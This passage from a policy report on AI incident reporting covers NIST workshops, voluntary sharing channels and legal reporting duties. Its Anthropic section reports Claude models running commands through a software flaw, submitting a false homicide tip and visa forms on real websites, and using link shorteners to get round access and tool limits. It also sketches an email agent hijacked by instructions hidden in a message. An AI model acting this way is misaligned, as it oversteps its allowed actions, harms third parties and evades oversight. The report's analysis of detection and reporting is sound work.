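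| A hiring program wrongly rejects more women than men | Not in the usual sense | Probably not |

The last row would count as an AI incident in many older collections. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, described its 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents, which covered discrimination and user error as well as deliberate attacks. A count of "AI incidents" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose definition it uses.

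### The May 2026 workshop

Raunak and Cihon (2026) opened a NIST workshop on AI incident response on 14 May 2026. They explained in *AI Incident Management* that the Trump administration had told NIST in its AI Action Plan to help bring AI into standards for incident response. NIST wanted participants to discuss definitions, describe the procedures they already used, and find gaps in its cybersecurity and AI guidance. It also asked about incidents that involve misuse but no security breach.

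The most useful distinction came from the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation that separates three activities people often call "reporting":

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that they can learn and prevent harm. The email agent's vendor might send other vendors the text of the hostile message.
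- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority, after a qualifying event and within a set time. The information usually travels one way.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The vendor might switch off the agent's ability to send attachments while its engineers look for the cause.

A law that requires only the formal notice may do nothing for the other two. By the time a regulator reads a report filed on the fifteenth day, the payroll file is long gone, and other vendors may still not know what the hostile message looked like.

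Another speaker, Turri (2026), wanted government to collect more of the information. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* proposed a mandatory repository under federal oversight and a channel that removes names so that engineers and whistleblowers can describe failures without fear. It also suggested registering AI systems before anything goes wrong, so that an investigator could see which version of the email agent the firm was running and when the vendor last retrained it.

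NIST has since issued two documents, the October practices and a workshop report on 2 November. The last three practices cover reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the workshop report, says that more than 400 people took part and lists an update to SP 800-61 as future work. NIST also plans to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. This division matters for the email agent because the accounting firm has the mail log, the vendor has the agent's instructions, and a third company may have built the underlying model.

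### Five voluntary channels

NIST has not set up an incident hub of the kind its supporters proposed in 2024. American companies have several other places to send information, though only the first three in this table are clearly operating:

| Channel | Who sends and who receives | What it carries | Protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, to one another | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities | An agreement among members | Operating |
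| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone sends; participating organisations receive | Attacks on AI systems and accidents | MITRE removes identifying details | Operating |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone sends; the public receives | Mostly incidents already in the news | None, since entries are public | Operating |
| AI information-sharing centre (AI-ISAC) | AI companies, government and critical infrastructure | Threats to and from AI | Undecided | Planned |
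| Clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 | Industry and federal agencies | Software vulnerabilities and patches | Unsettled when the order came out | Due in July 2026; little public evidence of use |

The Frontier Model Forum's members have the most incident information to share. In March 2025, the forum announced that all of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed an agreement to exchange it. Members keep these exchanges private, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works. A small vendor that builds its email agent on a member's model would learn of a new hijacking method through the forum only if that member passed on the warning.

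MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened its AI incident-reporting scheme in October 2024. Of the five channels, it is most like NASA's reporting system for pilots, but no statute stops a regulator or a court from demanding the original report. MITRE publishes little about how many reports it receives.

The AI Incident Database has the opposite strengths. It holds well over a thousand incidents, and a victim or journalist can add one that the company would prefer not to publicize. But its editors depend heavily on press coverage, so they would probably never hear about the accounting firm's payroll file unless someone complained publicly.

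An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets companies in one industry exchange warnings about attacks. Banks and power companies have had them for years. In July 2025, the AI Action Plan called for an AI ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive later quoted Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, who said a draft memo was going through the agencies and there was no timeline. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel it needed "a separate, parallel group". The forum already has some of the features of such a group.

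In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump told the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency to form the clearinghouse by 2 July. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the order left open who would take part, how the government would keep information confidential, and who would be liable. The Congressional Research Service added that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run it in 2027. The clearinghouse is also meant for patchable flaws, and there may be no patch for a language model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in an email.

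### What the law requires

Three laws oblige developers of the most advanced models to report, but only after serious events:

| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large developers of frontier models |
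| What they report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | Four kinds of critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Safety incidents, defined much as in California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
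| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The Code of Practice sets the shortest reporting deadline, two days, for disruption of critical infrastructure. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The AI Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems depends on the rules that the EU has postponed.

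Under California's definition, theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The state exempts reports from its public records law, which removes one deterrent that a company would face in reporting to NIST.

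None of these laws would make the small vendor report the hijacked email agent. If the payroll file contained Social Security numbers, state data-breach laws would probably require the accounting firm to notify its client or the people affected. That notice would identify whose data had leaked, but it would not have to include how a sentence in an email had taken over the agent.

A federal rule for critical infrastructure may eventually cover more cases. A 2022 law requires companies such as power suppliers to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gave September as the expected date for the final rule, but it was still awaiting White House review in November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA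 Mandate Waits* (2026). CISA had meanwhile expanded its incident form to collect more detail on attackers' techniques, but this will help little with incidents that involve no attacker.

### How a warning could start a legal deadline

The Frontier Model Forum warned the workshop against information-sharing schemes that "inadvertently trigger reporting obligations". This is a risk because some reporting deadlines start when a company knows, or should know, that an incident has happened.

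Suppose a large developer notices odd behaviour in a model's logs and sends the other members of the forum a tentative warning on the 3rd of the month. On the 12th, it confirms that the model caused an injury that qualifies under New York's law. If the state treats the warning as proof that the developer had good reason to believe an incident had occurred, the report was due on the 6th. If only the confirmation counts, it is due on the 15th. A cautious lawyer would advise the developer to warn nobody until the 12th, and the other companies would lose nine days to check their own models.

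The company that receives a warning has a similar problem. Some companies might prefer not to try the attack, because if it works, their engineers may have to go through months of customer logs to find out whether anyone has used it.

The forum is supported by companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in limiting the reporting duty. If legislators exempted everything that companies had shared with one another, a developer could discuss a serious incident with its competitors and never tell the authorities. Most of the problem could be solved by a narrower rule, under which sending or receiving a warning would not by itself prove knowledge of an incident, but companies would still have to report the underlying event.

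The forum also asked for deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. That seems a better argument for reporting in stages than for long deadlines. The EU's Code of Practice provides for an initial report followed by fuller ones, so a developer can report an incident before understanding its cause.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

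One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it also sells to customers, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

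The dates show where the time went:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew about the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip, and the police system treats it as spam | Nobody |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip in its test logs | Anthropic |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the Philadelphia police | Anthropic and the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | Everyone |

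Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites a local television station, gives the date of the discovery, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date of the notice. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay lasted 81 days, and the tip went undetected for the first 72.

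No reporting channel could have passed on the news during those 72 days. The three laws would not have helped either, because their deadlines depend on what the developer knows, and a false tip that the police never investigated is well below their thresholds. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied, it would have expired on 1 October, six days before Anthropic contacted the police, and the notice would have gone to a state office in New York.

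For the remaining nine days, the best channel was a telephone call to the police. The Frontier Model Forum's categories did not fit a false witness statement well. MITRE could have accepted an anonymised account, which would have helped other developers but would not have informed the police. The AI Incident Database could have published an entry, but only after someone had made the story public. The practices from NIST and the security agencies, which put affected parties first in their reporting stage, came out a week after Anthropic's report.

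Better monitoring could have saved much more time. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, dates the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department to May and August. If the company had spotted the May applications at the time, it could have banned form submissions two months before the false tip, then warned other developers that an agent may fill in a real form when a practice copy fails to load.

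Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for other incidents that summer. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January, and noticed the omission in August only because it was gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found nothing else as serious.

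The same evaluation partner built all four tests, and in each one a configuration error connected the model to the internet. Detecting the first incident quickly might have prevented the other three. Preparing evidence for an outsider also revealed an incident that the company's own search had missed, so sharing information can improve detection as well as spread what a company already knows.

### From incidents to tests

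Testers can use a well-described incident to write a better test. For the false tip, they could build a copy of a police web page, give an agent the same loose instructions, and count how often it submits invented testimony. They could then vary the page, with a visa form in one version and a complaint about a doctor in another, and keep some versions private. By comparing results before and after a repair, they could tell whether the developer had fixed the general fault or only taught the model to avoid police websites.

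Monitoring after release could show whether the test predicts anything. NIST AI 800-4 (2026) surveys current practices and difficulties in such monitoring, based on workshops with practitioners and a review of research, but doesn't prescribe a test.

Incident reports usually omit how often people used the system, which monitoring can supply. Suppose one vendor reports 12 emails sent to the wrong person and another reports 6. If the first vendor's agent sent 4 million emails and the second's sent 500,000, the rates are 3 and 12 per million. The vendor with fewer incidents therefore has the worse agent, provided both vendors look equally hard for errors. If the second agent had made only one such error per million emails in a testbed, the testbed's mailboxes were probably too easy, or the vendor's customers were using the agent in ways the testers hadn't imagined.

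Incidents have already changed how organisations run tests. After its July 2026 incident, UK AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built that blocks a model's action when the model tries aggressively to escape a test or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier would probably not have stopped the false tip, because the model was supposed to be online. After finding the tip, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

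These changes affected containment more than they affected what the tests measure. They came from organisations studying their own tests or, in UK AISI's case, working directly with the model's developer. There appears to be no public example of NIST building a test from a customer's incident reported through one of the five voluntary channels.
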